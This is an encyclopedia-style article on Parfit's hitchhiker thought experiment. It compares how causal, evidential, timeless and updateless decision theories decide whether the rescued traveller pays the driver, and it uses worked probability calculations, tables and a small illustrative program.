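# Parfit's hitchhiker after the rescue: whether timeless, updateless and functional decision theories pay the driver

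## The hitchhiker, the driver and the standard theories, 1984–2006

Parfit's hitchhiker is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose given her beliefs and goals. A traveller is dying in a desert. A driver stops and offers to take her to the city in return for money that she can hand over only after they arrive. He will have no way to make her pay, but he is very good at predicting whether she will, and he leaves behind anyone he expects not to. The question is whether she should pay once she is in the city, when paying would gain her nothing more.

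The case is useful because theories that agree about most everyday choices disagree about it. The two standard theories of rational choice are causal decision theory (CDT), under which an agent picks the act with the best effects, and evidential decision theory (EDT), under which she picks the act that would be the best news. A traveller who follows either theory would refuse to pay once she reached the city, so a driver who predicts this will probably leave her in the desert. Three newer theories handle such predictions differently: timeless decision theory (2009–2010), updateless decision theory (from 2009) and functional decision theory (2017).

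### Parfit's desert

Derek Parfit (1984) told the original story in *Reasons and Persons*. It is milder than the later versions, since nobody dies, and it names no sum. The narrator's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver around, a stranger, and promises a great reward for a lift home, which he can pay only when they get there. He is "transparent", in that a blush or his tone of voice gives away any lie. He is also "never self-denying", Parfit's term for someone who never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying would be worse for him once he is home, so he knows that he would break his promise. The stranger can see this, and the narrator spends the night in the desert.

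A sincere promise would get the narrator home, but Parfit argues that he cannot simply decide to keep one, because a person cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do. The narrator knows that the payment will be a pure loss when it falls due, and that he never accepts a pure loss. To decide sincerely to pay, he would have to believe that his character was going to change, and Parfit assumes that he would believe this only if it were true.

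Parfit's target was the Self-interest Theory, which holds that each person's supremely rational aim is for his own life to go as well as possible, and that it is irrational to do what one believes will be worse for oneself. The story shows that a man who never does what he believes will be worse for him can end up worse off than a man who sometimes does. Parfit does not count this against the theory. On this theory, the narrator's aim is for his life to go well, and having a rational character is not a separate part of that aim. If he would do better as a trustworthy person, the theory implies that he should make himself trustworthy if he can.

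Parfit denies that paying the driver must be rational just because it was rational to become a promise-keeper. He uses two other stories to show why. In one, an armed robber threatens to shoot the narrator's children unless the narrator opens his safe. The narrator swallows a drug that makes him crazy for a while, so that no threat can move him. Taking the drug is rational, but the things he does under its influence are not. In the other story, two people live on an island, and one forces the other to work for him by threatening to blow them both up. The companion turns himself into someone who ignores all threats, which ends his slavery at a small risk. Then the bomber, forgetting the change for a moment, repeats the threat over a coconut. His companion ignores it and both of them die. Parfit holds that it was irrational to throw away two lives over a coconut, even though it had been rational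 to acquire the disposition that led to this. He calls such cases "rational irrationality".

Parfit therefore concludes from the desert case that it can be rational to make oneself a person who keeps promises even when doing so is against one's interest, but that keeping such a promise is still irrational under the Self-interest Theory. He argues that the advantages of being trustworthy do not show otherwise, though he allows that there may be other grounds for thinking it rational to keep such promises. David Gauthier, a philosopher who had argued that acting rationally requires acting morally, was not convinced, and Parfit tried to refute him a second time in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001).

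### The standard version

Later writers raised the stakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who went on to propose timeless decision theory, wrote a version in which the traveller is running out of water and close to death, the price of the ride is $100 from a cash machine, and the driver is an expert reader of facial expressions. The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, still introduces the case with his wording on its page *Parfit's Hitchhiker*. Greene's doctoral dissertation, *Rationality and Success* (2013), set the reward at $1,000 and valued the rescue at $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) used the same amounts and made the driver 99% accurate.

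With the standard numbers, rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the traveller, paying the driver costs her $1,000, and the driver judges correctly 99% of the time whether she will pay. The dollars measure how much she values each outcome, with death in the desert at zero. If she reaches the city, she ends with $999,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses.

The numbers settle the problem only under further conditions, which Greene spells out. The traveller cares only about getting to safety and keeping her money, not about honesty or gratitude. She cannot bind herself in advance, and the driver cannot punish her afterwards. If any of these conditions fails, her choice in the city may change. A traveller who would feel $2,000 worse for cheating the man who saved her would pay on any of the theories, so the case would not distinguish between them.

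The driver's exact abilities are also in question. Parfit's stranger sees through lies, and so does the driver in Yudkowsky and Soares's version. Greene argues that lie detection matters only if it lets the driver predict whether the traveller will pay. If the traveller sincerely believes that she will pay, but the driver expects her to change her mind in the city, her sincerity is no reason to carry her. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by assuming that the traveller is smart enough to know what she will do on arrival, so if she honestly says she will pay, she will.

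Once the driver can predict whether the hitchhiker will pay, it is easy to confuse the question of what sort of person it is good to be in the desert with the question of what to do in the city.

If 1,000 travellers in the desert would pay and 1,000 would refuse, a driver who predicts with 99% accuracy carries 990 of the payers and 10 of the refusers. The payers average 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010, and the refusers average 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. With these stakes, payers do better on average as soon as the driver's accuracy passes roughly 50.03%. Greene thinks that people often predict one another at least slightly better than chance, for instance when a parole board or a future spouse judges how someone will behave.

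Parfit and both causal and evidential decision theorists can accept this sum. If the traveller had a drug or a device that would force her to pay on arrival, they would all tell her to use it, because using it would get her the ride. Greene points out that this would be a different decision problem, with an extra option. In the hitchhiker case she has neither, and she chooses freely when she arrives.

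### The choice in the city

To see what the standard theories make of that choice, start with what arriving does to the traveller's beliefs. Updating means revising probabilities after an observation, so that whatever the observation rules out drops to zero and the remaining possibilities grow to fill the space. Say she began the day unsure whether she was a payer or a refuser, at even odds. Four possibilities were open to her in the desert:

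| Possibility | Before the ride | In the city |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay, and the driver takes her | 49.5% | 99% |
| She would pay, and the driver leaves her | 0.5% | 0% |
| She would refuse, and the driver takes her | 0.5% | 1% |
| She would refuse, and the driver leaves her | 49.5% | 0% |

When the hitchhiker sees the city, she rules out the two outcomes in which the driver leaves her in the desert. The probability that she got her ride is now 100%, whether or not she pays.

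EDT works by conditioning. For each act, the agent takes her updated beliefs, adds the supposition that she performs the act, and reads off the expected value. In the desert, the supposition that she will pay is excellent news, since it lifts the chance of rescue from 1% to 99%. In the city that link is gone. Given that she is there and pays, she has $999,000, and given that she is there and refuses, she has $1,000,000. Learning that she had paid would be bad news, worth exactly $1,000 less, so the evidential decision theorist keeps the money. (The comparison needs both acts to have some probability above zero, because nobody can condition on an event she is certain will not happen.)

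The causal decision theorist reaches the same figures by intervention, which means setting a variable in a model to a chosen value and recomputing only what depends on it. Yudkowsky and Soares use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's version, in which the model includes a graph of what causes what and a "do" operation performs the intervention. Setting the traveller's act to "pay" lowers her bank balance by $1,000 but leaves the driver's judgement and the ride unchanged, because they lie upstream of her act. Again she compares $999,000 with $1,000,000, and she refuses.

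Both theorists refuse to pay once they see the city, but only the evidential decision theorist refuses because she has seen it. Suppose the traveller is blindfolded and must choose, after the driver has decided, whether to pay if she turns out to be in the city. Let r be the probability that he took her. The causal decision theorist values paying at r × $999,000 and refusing at r × $1,000,000, so she refuses for any r above zero. The evidential decision theorist would choose to pay, because without seeing the city she would still treat her paying as strong evidence that she was rescued.

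The traveller can also foresee her refusal in the desert, before she answers the driver, and so can anyone who knows how she thinks. If she follows CDT or EDT, she cannot honestly say that she will pay. She says yes anyway, and 99 times in 100 the driver detects the lie and leaves her there. Greene places the loss at this stage, before she has any choice about paying. By the time she has that choice, she has already secured the million, and only the thousand depends on what she does.

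An act is something the agent does in the situation she is in, while a policy is a plan that assigns an act to every observation she might make. The traveller decides whether to pay after only one observation, that she is in the city, so her policies are "if in the city, pay" and "if in the city, refuse". Once she has had the ride, the act of paying costs her $1,000 and gains her nothing. But the policy of paying is worth $989,010, compared with $10,000 for the policy of refusing.

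That second comparison assumes that the hitchhiker values the policies using the beliefs she held in the desert, before she ruled out any possibilities, and that the driver's judgement varies with her policy. The blindfolded causal decision theorist meets the first condition but refuses to pay because she holds his judgement fixed. The evidential decision theorist in the city takes full account of the evidence her choice provides, but she also refuses, because she has already updated on being in the city.

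### Newcomb's problem, closed and open

Decision theorists had been arguing over a close relative of this case since 1969, when the philosopher Robert Nozick published a puzzle named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put the $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B. She has already left. Should the agent take both boxes or only box B?

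The causal decision theorist takes both boxes. If the probability that box B is full is p, taking box B alone is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is. The evidential decision theorist takes only box B. Given that she takes only box B, it is 99% likely to be full, so that choice is worth $990,000. Given that she takes both, box B is only 1% likely to be full, so that choice is worth $11,000.

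If box B is also transparent, the agent can see what the predictor did before she chooses. Yudkowsky and Soares credit this version to Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006). In their statement of it, the predictor fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 behind. As Greene notes, Allan Gibbard and William Harper had described something similar long before. In their variant, the subject opens the opaque box before deciding whether to take the thousand. They used it to answer people who mocked causal decision theorists for ending up poor, since evidential decision theorists end up poor in this variant too.

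When causal and evidential decision theorists see that box B is full, they take both boxes, because that gets them $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000. The predictor expects this and nearly always leaves box B empty. Greene counts the evidential decision theorist's change of mind against evidential decision theory. The evidential theorist knows beforehand that she would take the extra $1,000 whether she saw a full box or an empty one, yet she turns it down while the box is shut.

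The open version matches the hitchhiker case at each step. Someone judges in advance whether the agent will give up $1,000 after receiving a benefit worth $1,000,000, and provides the benefit only if she will. The agent then sees that she has the benefit, by looking into the box in one case and around the city in the other. Finally, she chooses whether to give up the $1,000, by leaving box A on the table or by paying the driver, and nothing she does at that point can cause the benefit to vanish.

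| Transparent boxes | Value | Hitchhiker | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box B full, leaves the $1,000 | $1,000,000 | In the city, pays | $999,000 |
| Box B full, takes the $1,000 | $1,001,000 | In the city, refuses | $1,000,000 |
| Box B empty, takes the $1,000 | $1,000 | Left in the desert | $0 |

The hitchhiker's payoffs are all $1,000 lower because the hitchhiker already owned the $1,000 that the other agent finds in box A. Subtracting the same amount from every outcome doesn't change how the outcomes compare.

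Yet many people want to pay the driver and also want to take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this is because of how the two stories are told. In the box story the money is in plain view, while the desert story draws attention to the risk of death, and refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life. Greene's conditions rule out betrayal as a reason to pay, since his traveller doesn't care about promises or gratitude. A reader who still wants her to pay needs a reason that would also apply to the boxes. Since 2017, the main dispute about the case has been whether there is a good reason of this kind.

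Whether the transparent Newcomb problem matches the hitchhiker case depends on what the predictor predicts. A stricter predictor could fill box B only for an agent who would take it alone whether it looked full or empty. To qualify for the million, she would have to be willing to leave the $1,000 even if she saw that box B was empty, and so get nothing. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Drescher, the prediction concerns only what she would do if box B were full, so an agent who would take the $1,000 on seeing it empty can still qualify for the million. The hitchhiker case is like Drescher's version because the driver considers only what the traveller will do in the city, and a traveller left in the desert has nobody to pay.

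## 2009–2010: timeless decision theory and the agent who knows she is in the city

In July 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed that the traveller pays under his timeless decision theory (TDT). He made the claim in passing in a LessWrong post, *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, which was mostly about cases the theory could not yet handle. He said TDT already covered the hitchhiker, Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

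Yudkowsky also described timeless decision theory's answers as "reflectively consistent". An agent's way of deciding is reflectively consistent if she would choose to keep it even when she could rewrite it. A causal decision theorist who expects to need lifts out of deserts would rewrite hers. Yudkowsky's agent was meant to pay without rewriting herself or relying on any device that bound her in advance.

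He gave no calculation in the July post, because he thought a proper account would take a long series of posts. He did say that the theory worked only where the other party's behaviour depended solely on the agent's own choice in the case at hand. The hitchhiker case meets this condition, since the driver considers only what the traveller will do in the city.

### Two calculators

Yudkowsky outlined the theory in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (August 2009). His one-sentence summary is that an agent should choose as though she controlled the output of the abstract computation she is carrying out, wherever anyone else runs or simulates that computation. His argument starts with a pair of calculators.

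A factory on Earth builds two calculators, sets each to work out 123 × 456, and sends one to Mars and the other to Venus. An engineer has examined both down to the last transistor, but she hasn't done the multiplication herself. If she hears that the calculator on Mars is showing 56,088, she will expect the one on Venus to show 56,088 as well.

Under the ordinary rules for causal networks, the two displays should not be correlated for the engineer. If neither of two events causes the other, they can be correlated only through something further back that influences both. Once an observer knows everything about their common causes, and nothing about any common effect, learning about one event should tell her nothing about the other. For example, if she reads a letter, seals copies of it in two envelopes, and sends one to Mars and the other to Venus, opening the one on Mars teaches her nothing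 about the one on Venus. But the engineer already knows everything about the factory and the machines, and the two displays are still correlated for her.

Yudkowsky concludes that the network is missing a node for the product 123 × 456, which the engineer doesn't know and both displays depend on. He calls this logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the result of a calculation even though every step is known in advance. The extra node behaves like an ordinary cause even when the machines are imperfect. If two calculators out of three show 56,088 and the third shows 56,086, the displays are evidence about the correct product, and the third calculator is probably faulty.

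An agent who has not yet decided is in the engineer's position with regard to herself. She may know exactly how she makes decisions and how a predictor has studied her, but not what she will decide. Her uncertainty about her act is correlated with her uncertainty about the prediction, although neither event causes the other. So her network needs a node for the output of her own decision computation, with arrows from it to her act and to the prediction.

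In the hitchhiker case, the network looks like this:

| Part of the network | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Her computation's output, given "I am in the city" | Her way of deciding |
| Her act in the city | The output |
| Whether the driver judges her correctly | Chance (99% yes) |
| The driver's judgement | The output, and whether he judges correctly |
| The rescue | The driver's judgement |
| Her final wealth | The rescue and her act |

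The driver is like a calculator with a 1% fault rate, except that he looks at the traveller's face instead of running her computation. According to the LessWrong wiki, what her computation will produce in the city still affects what he sees, because it determines what she knows about herself in the desert, and she can't keep that knowledge out of her expression.

### Setting the output

A timeless agent compares her options by intervention, as a causal decision theorist does, but she intervenes on the output of her computation rather than on her physical act. When she sets that output to "refuse", she also recomputes the driver's judgement and the rescue, because both depend on the output. Setting only her physical act to "refuse" would leave the judgement unchanged.

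In symbols, she picks the act a with the highest total, over all outcomes o, of

U(o) × P(C = a □→ o | K)

U(o) is how much she values the outcome, C is the output of her own computation, and K is everything else she knows, which Yudkowsky writes as "rest of universe". The boxed arrow marks a counterfactual, so the second factor is the probability that o would occur if C were a.

Setting the output also cuts it off from its causes, so when the agent supposes that she refuses, she draws no conclusions about what made her a person who refuses. This matters when an act is only a symptom of something bad. Suppose a gene gives people both a taste for cigarettes and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. An evidential decision theorist may abstain because smoking would be bad news about her genes. A timeless agent starts from what she can already observe about her own computation, including that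 she likes cigarettes. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the gene, so she smokes.

Gary Drescher, whose book was the source of the transparent Newcomb problem, wondered in the comments to *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* whether Yudkowsky was assuming the answer he wanted. If one stipulates that changing the agent's output also changes the prediction, she obviously does better by giving up the thousand. Yudkowsky replied with the example of the calculators, arguing that anyone who accepts the rules of causal networks has to include a node for the computation's output, because otherwise the network cannot represent the correlation. Drescher had added that the worry grows when the two parties are only roughly alike. The hitchhiker is such a case, because a driver who reads faces has no copy of the traveller's mind to run. The arrow from her output to his judgement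 is there only because the puzzle stipulates that this dependence, and nothing else, makes him right 99% of the time. Yudkowsky conceded that he had no general procedure for drawing such networks, and that in philosophers' puzzles the structure is given in the story.

Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) presented the theory in full as an extension of causal decision networks that represents the decision-maker as one of several correlated computations. He argued that the theory recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, cooperating in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, and making the same choice as a causal decision theorist in Solomon's Problem, a problem of the same kind as the smoking case. He also argued that causal and evidential decision theorists would choose to imitate a timeless agent on a large class of problems if they could.

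The timing of that option matters for the hitchhiker. Yudkowsky had pointed out in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), a reply to Drescher, that a causal decision theorist who reconsiders her method at 7 a.m. would adopt timeless reasoning only where her new way of thinking could have a physical effect after 7 a.m. She would treat earlier predictions as before, since changing her method now cannot affect them. A traveller who changes her method in the desert, before the driver judges her, will therefore pay. If she changes it in his car after he has judged her, she will not pay him for this ride.

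### What gives way in the city

In the same reply to Drescher, Yudkowsky explained how his agent treats things she has already observed. She takes the starting state of her own computation as given and makes no further inferences about whatever influenced it. If she knows some of the consequences of her output, she recalculates what they would have been had the output been different. His example was the hitchhiker, with a price of $100. In the city, the agent reasons that if she had decided not to pay, the driver would have left her in the desert, so refusing still comes out worse than paying.

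With the standard numbers, she calculates the same expected values as the two policies had in the desert, $989,010 for paying and $10,000 for refusing. She does this in one step, without separately considering what sort of person to be. According to Yudkowsky, she would pay even if she had known nothing about the driver's prediction at the time, as long as he could credibly show afterwards that he had been predicting with reasonable accuracy. If he had tossed a coin instead, paying would be worth $499,500 and refusing $500,000, so she would keep her money.

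It is suspicious that the traveller's figures match those from the desert. She can now see the city and knows for certain that she got the ride, yet her calculation includes a 99% chance that the driver would have left a refuser behind. Why is she allowed to treat something she has already seen as uncertain?

Drescher had argued that an agent who asks "what if I did that?" nearly always has to suspend something she knows. He imagined an agent choosing among several acts, where act number i is worth exactly i. She works out that act 7 is worth 7. Then she considers act 6 and reasons that, since she always takes the best option, act 6 must be worth at least 7 if she takes it. But it is worth 6. To get a sensible answer, she has to drop either the premise about the act's value or the premise that she always takes the best option. Drescher argued that decision theories differ in which premises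 they have an agent drop.

The traveller in the city believes that the driver took her and that the driver judges people correctly. If she supposes that she refuses to pay, these beliefs conflict, because a driver who judged a refuser correctly would not have taken her. She can resolve the conflict by supposing either that the driver made a mistake or that there was no rescue.

Under Pearl's mathematics, she can change the output first and then take account of what she has seen, or do the two in the reverse order. The order makes no difference here for a causal decision theorist, because the rescue does not depend on her act. But it determines whether an agent who intervenes on her computation's output pays the driver. Yudkowsky gave no figures for either procedure, so the calculations that follow are this reference's own.

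### Holding the rescue fixed

Suppose the traveller sets her output to "refuse" before she takes account of having arrived. The network gives her a 1% chance of rescue. She then takes account of being in the city, which rules out the 99% of cases in which the driver left her. In the remaining cases he misjudged her, and she has $1,000,000. If she instead sets the output to "pay" and then takes account of the rescue, she has $999,000.

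| Output | Chance of rescue, given that she is in the city | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 100% | $999,000 |
| Refuse | 100% | $1,000,000 |

So she refuses, and saves $1,000. The network still has a node for her computation, with an arrow to the driver's judgement, but the arrow no longer affects her decision, because her observation that she is in the city sets the chance of rescue to 100% whether she pays or refuses.

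The causal and evidential decision theorists made the same calculation in the city. A timeless agent who calculated this way would still take one box in the ordinary Newcomb problem, where she cannot see inside box B. But in the hitchhiker case and with transparent boxes, she would act as the causal and evidential theorists do.

### Recomputing the rescue

Now suppose she takes account of the rescue first. She may learn from it something about the background facts in her network, those that do not depend on her output. The only such fact that matters here is whether the driver judged her correctly on this occasion. She revises her opinion about that, then sets the output and works out whether the driver would have taken her.

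Let q be the probability she gave, before the ride, to the possibility that her computation would produce "pay". The driver takes her if she is a payer and he is right, or if she is a refuser and he is wrong. The chance of rescue was therefore

0.99q + 0.01(1 − q) = 0.01 + 0.98q

and, given that she was rescued, the chance that the driver judged her correctly is

a = 0.99q / (0.01 + 0.98q)

If she sets the output to "pay", she gets the ride if the driver is accurate, so paying is worth a × $999,000. If she sets it to "refuse", she gets the ride only if he is inaccurate, so refusing is worth (1 − a) × $1,000,000. Paying is better when a is more than 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 0.50025. Putting the formula for a into this inequality and solving for q gives a threshold of about 0.01001, so she pays if, before the ride, she thought the chance that she would pay was more than about 1%.

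| Her prior chance of paying (q) | Chance the driver was accurate (a) | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | $997,880 | $1,121 |
| 50% | 99% | $989,010 | $10,000 |
| 10% | 91.7% | $915,750 | $83,333 |
| 1% | 50% | $499,500 | $500,000 |
| 0.1% | 9.0% | $90,074 | $909,836 |

At even odds, an accurate driver and an inaccurate one would each have rescued her half the time, so being rescued gives her no evidence about the driver's accuracy. The second row therefore matches the sum from Yudkowsky's method when she leaves that accuracy at 99%. Above even odds the rescue makes her trust the driver more, and below even odds it makes her trust him less.

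In the last row, the traveller gave herself a 0.1% chance of paying, so she is surprised to find herself in the city. Either the driver made a mistake, which happens one time in a hundred, or she is a payer after all, which she thought a one-in-a-thousand possibility. The mistake is about ten times more likely. If the driver was mistaken about her, then had she been a payer, the driver would have taken her for a refuser and left her to die. She concludes that paying would probably have led to her death, so she refuses.

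Once the hitchhiker has reached the city, she knows the driver judged that she would pay, because otherwise he would not have taken her. His judgment was therefore correct if and only if she pays. The condition that a must be above 50.025% then means that she should pay if, having arrived, she thinks she is more than 50.025% likely to do so. An agent therefore has a good reason to do whatever she expects to do, whether that is paying or refusing, and if she acts on it, her expectation will prove correct.

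But the agent who expects to refuse to pay fares worse, because she will nearly always die in the desert. The few such agents who survive will each have a seemingly sound argument that the driver made a mistake.

The 1% figure also depends on how the driver's mistakes are modelled. In the network above, a driver who is wrong about the traveller would have been wrong whichever way she was going to choose. Another model gives him a 1% chance of misjudging her if she is a payer and an independent 1% chance if she is a refuser. A driver who took a refuser by mistake would then almost certainly have taken her if she had been a payer too, and the threshold for q falls from about 1% to about 0.011%. It stays above zero because a traveller who was practically certain to refuse would still value refusing at $1,000,000 and paying at $989,010. The threshold disappears only if the driver is perfect,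 because anyone he took is then a payer, and any traveller who gave herself some chance of paying will pay.

### Which calculation the theory calls for

Yudkowsky consistently had his agent recompute whether she would have been rescued. Wei Dai had proposed updateless decision theory on LessWrong a few days before Yudkowsky's outline, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, came out. In the comments on the outline, Dai asked what Yudkowsky gained by using causal networks. Dai's own approach, which looked simpler, was to take "my computation produces this output" as a premise and reason from there. Yudkowsky replied that the hitchhiker, after reaching safety, will still compute that she would not have been picked up if her output had been to refuse to pay.

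An agent who updates on the rescue and then merely reasons from the premise that she refuses will not get this result. From "I refuse" and "I am in the city" she can validly infer that the driver erred, so the rescue stays fixed and refusing saves her $1,000. The intervention blocks that inference because it changes her output without letting her revise her view of the driver. Yudkowsky also noted that the intervention's advantage might vanish in a theory like Dai's that never updates.

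His rule does not settle whether she should revise her estimate of the driver's accuracy before she intervenes. Under the rule, she leaves alone whatever is upstream of her output and recomputes whatever is downstream, but the driver's accuracy is neither. The phrase "rest of universe" in his formula suggests that she should use everything she knows, in which case the rescue counts as evidence about the driver, as in the second sum. Most travellers make the same choice either way, but one who is nearly sure that she will refuse pays if she leaves the accuracy at 99% and refuses if she revises it.

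A puzzle from the same discussion suggests that Yudkowsky had thought about observations of this sort. A commenter described a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent, before choosing, sees a large number that is prime or composite depending on whether the money is in the box. The puzzle is whether she can make the number prime by choosing one box. Yudkowsky replied that she does not control whether that number is prime, but she does control whether it was put on the paper because it passed a test for primes or a test for composites. Similarly, the traveller does not control whether the driver was having a good day, but she does control whether a driver having a good day gave her a lift.

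The LessWrong wiki reaches Yudkowsky's conclusion and says that it does not depend on updatelessness. A timeless agent pays "even without the updateless feature" because she recomputes the sum, reasoning that if her algorithm had produced a refusal in the city, she would have died in the desert. In the wiki's version, the driver is extremely good at reading faces and has asked the traveller whether she can honestly say that she will pay. A traveller who gets the ride after that conversation has little reason to think she deceived him, so revising her estimate of his accuracy would not change her decision.

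Dai raised the case for refusal as a question in the same comments. He imagined two similar agents playing a Prisoner's Dilemma in turn, with the second player able to see the first player's move. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, all correlation between the players disappears once the second has seen that move, and he asked Yudkowsky whether the same happens in TDT. The driver also moves first, and the traveller can see what he did. If seeing his move ends the correlation, her refusal has no effect on the rescue, and she keeps the $1,000. Yudkowsky's remarks about the hitchhiker imply that the correlation survives, at least in this case, because he treats the link between her output and the driver's judgement as an arrow in the network, and the arrow remains after she learns what the driver's judgement was.

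That reply depends on having the arrows right, and the theory was vague about them. *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010), a post by Drescher, opens with Yudkowsky's instruction that the agent should treat her choice as determining not only her own computation but all "other computations dependent on that logical computation". "Dependent" could mean that the agent would infer something new about the other computation if she learned her own output. That definition is too broad in the city, where learning that she refuses would lead her to infer that the driver made a mistake, so his mistakes would depend on her too. If she treats his mistakes as under her control, then setting her output to "refuse" also sets the driver to "wrong", and she gets her ride either way. To get the answer Yudkowsky wanted, the network must have an arrow from her output to the driver's judgement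 and none from her output to his accuracy, and she must draw it that way before she starts to reason from the rescue.

Altair (2023), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, claims that a timeless agent consistently wins on these problems, whereas causal and evidential decision theorists systematically fail. Yudkowsky was more cautious in 2009, saying that TDT, with the network set up properly, solved 95% of the Newcomblike problems he had seen in the literature. The theory was for problems in which the agent's payoff depends on what her algorithm actually outputs, not on what it would have output in other circumstances.

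The hitchhiker falls inside that boundary because the driver's offer depends on what the traveller would do in the city, where she now is. Yudkowsky's agent updates on what she sees, and he acknowledged that she therefore ignores what might have happened if a coin that has already landed had come up the other way. The coin does not depend on the output of her decision procedure, so it stays as it fell when she considers a different output. The rescue does depend on that output, so when she considers not paying, she again counts the possibility of having been left behind, which she had ruled out on arrival.

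On Yudkowsky's account, then, the hitchhiker gave him no reason to abandon updating. But updating is what leads the traveller to refuse in the 0.1% row. She learns that she was rescued, takes this as a sign that the driver made a mistake, and so refuses to pay. If she evaluated the two policies with the beliefs she held in the desert, q would drop out of the calculation, and she would pay no matter how unlikely she had thought that was.

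## 2009–2012: what led from timeless to updateless decision theory

The doubtful traveller refused because she revised her probabilities when she saw the city. Updateless decision theory (UDT) leaves out that step, so an updateless agent compares paying and refusing using the beliefs she held in the desert. Although this repairs a weakness in how a timeless agent handles the hitchhiker, the LessWrong discussions of 2009 to 2012 suggest that a different problem prompted the change. Yudkowsky thought that TDT already dealt with the hitchhiker, but it could not deal with a bet on a coin that had already landed.

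### Dai's procedure

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, put UDT together from ideas then circulating on LessWrong and some of his own, because he saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish TDT soon. He treats the agent as a program, S, that can read its own source code. S receives an input X, containing all its memories and perceptions, and returns an output Y. To choose Y, S works out what would follow from returning each possible output on X.

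If S returns Y on input X, a direct consequence is that any program that calls S with X receives Y. Other consequences are logical. If another program always gives the same output as S, then S's output also determines that program's output, even if neither calls the other. Dai also allows weaker connections, such as a program that agrees with S on only some inputs. A driver who reads faces has a weaker connection of this kind. He does not run S, but the puzzle stipulates that his judgement matches S's output 99 times in 100.

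Dai treats the physical world as a program as well, one that runs S somewhere inside it. S may not know which program that is, so its designer gives it a list of programs it cares about, P1, P2 and so on, and a utility function U over the ways they might run. For each output Y, S forms a probability distribution P_Y over those ways of running, E1, E2 and so on. It then returns the Y with the highest total of

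P_Y(E1, E2, …) × U(E1, E2, …)

The probabilities come from what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine". He assumes that S has one and does not say how it works.

S uses the input X to identify which of its calls it is answering, not to change the weight of any program on the list. If a program never calls S on X and does not otherwise depend on S's answer, S can ignore it, because it adds the same amount to every option. But S never sets a program's probability to zero and scales up the rest.

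Dai uses an urn with five red and five white balls to show that an agent like this can still learn from experience. Balls are drawn without replacement, and before each draw S takes the list of draws so far as input and gives a probability that the next ball will be red. It scores better the more probability it gave to the colour that came up. If the first ball was red, S's best answer is 4/9, the same as ordinary updating gives. S's answer to the input "red" affects only the runs in which a red ball came out first. The runs that began with a white ball go the same way whatever it answers, so including them in the sum does not change which answer is best.

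### The hitchhiker as a program

Dai's first worked example was counterfactual mugging, the bet on the coin. The program below, which Dai did not write, adapts his program for that problem to the hitchhiker.

```
def P(driver):
    value = 0
    pays = (S("I am in the city") == "pay")
    if driver == "right":
        takes_her = pays
    if driver == "wrong":
        takes_her = not pays
    if takes_her:
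        value += 1000000
        if pays:
            value -= 1000
    return value
```

The argument "driver" records whether the driver judges this traveller correctly. S cares about two runs, P("right") with weight 0.99 and P("wrong") with weight 0.01. When S receives the input "I am in the city", it evaluates both answers.

| S's output on "I am in the city" | P("right"), weight 0.99 | P("wrong"), weight 0.01 | Weighted total |
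|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | In the city, $999,000 | In the desert, $0 | $989,010 |
| Refuse | In the desert, $0 | In the city, $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

So S returns "pay". The totals are the values the two policies had in the desert, because S kept its original weights when it learned it was in the city.

The traveller knows that her run does not end in the desert. S still has to count the runs that do, because whether a run ends there depends on what S returns in the city. S did not have to count the white-ball runs with the urn. If the list also included a run in which no car ever came, S could ignore it, because that run would be worth $0 whatever S returned.

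If S included the missing step, then for each output it would discard the run that ends in the desert and scale the other up to a weight of 1. Paying would then be worth $999,000 and refusing $1,000,000, so S would refuse, for the same reason as the causal and evidential decision theorists in the city.

The program does not include the traveller's earlier estimate of whether she would pay. The weights on "right" and "wrong" stay at 0.99 and 0.01 after the rescue, so she pays even if she had given herself a 0.1% chance of paying.

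The result depends on the lines of the program that make the driver's judgement follow S's output. The programmer writes those lines, just as whoever draws a timeless agent's network draws the arrow from her output to the driver's judgement. Faced with a real driver, S would need to use its mathematical intuition to estimate how closely his judgement follows its output. Dai admitted in the comments that his proposal had "huge gaps" and that he had little idea how to handle logical uncertainty systematically. Drescher's worry about building the answer into the model therefore applies to UDT as much as to TDT.

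In 2010 Dai changed the theory so that S chooses a whole policy before it looks at its input. McAllister (2011) writes out this version in symbols in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. The change does not affect the verdict on the hitchhiker, because the hitchhiker program uses S's output on only one input.

### A coin that has already landed

Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to LessWrong, invented counterfactual mugging. Yudkowsky's July 2009 post, *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, gives a version with the same stakes as the hitchhiker. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people's choices and never lies about the problems it sets, decides what it will do before tossing a fair coin. On heads, it will ask the agent for $1,000. On tails, it will give her $1,000,000 if and only if it predicts that she would have paid the $1,000 on heads. The coin lands heads, and Omega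 tells her all this and asks for the money.

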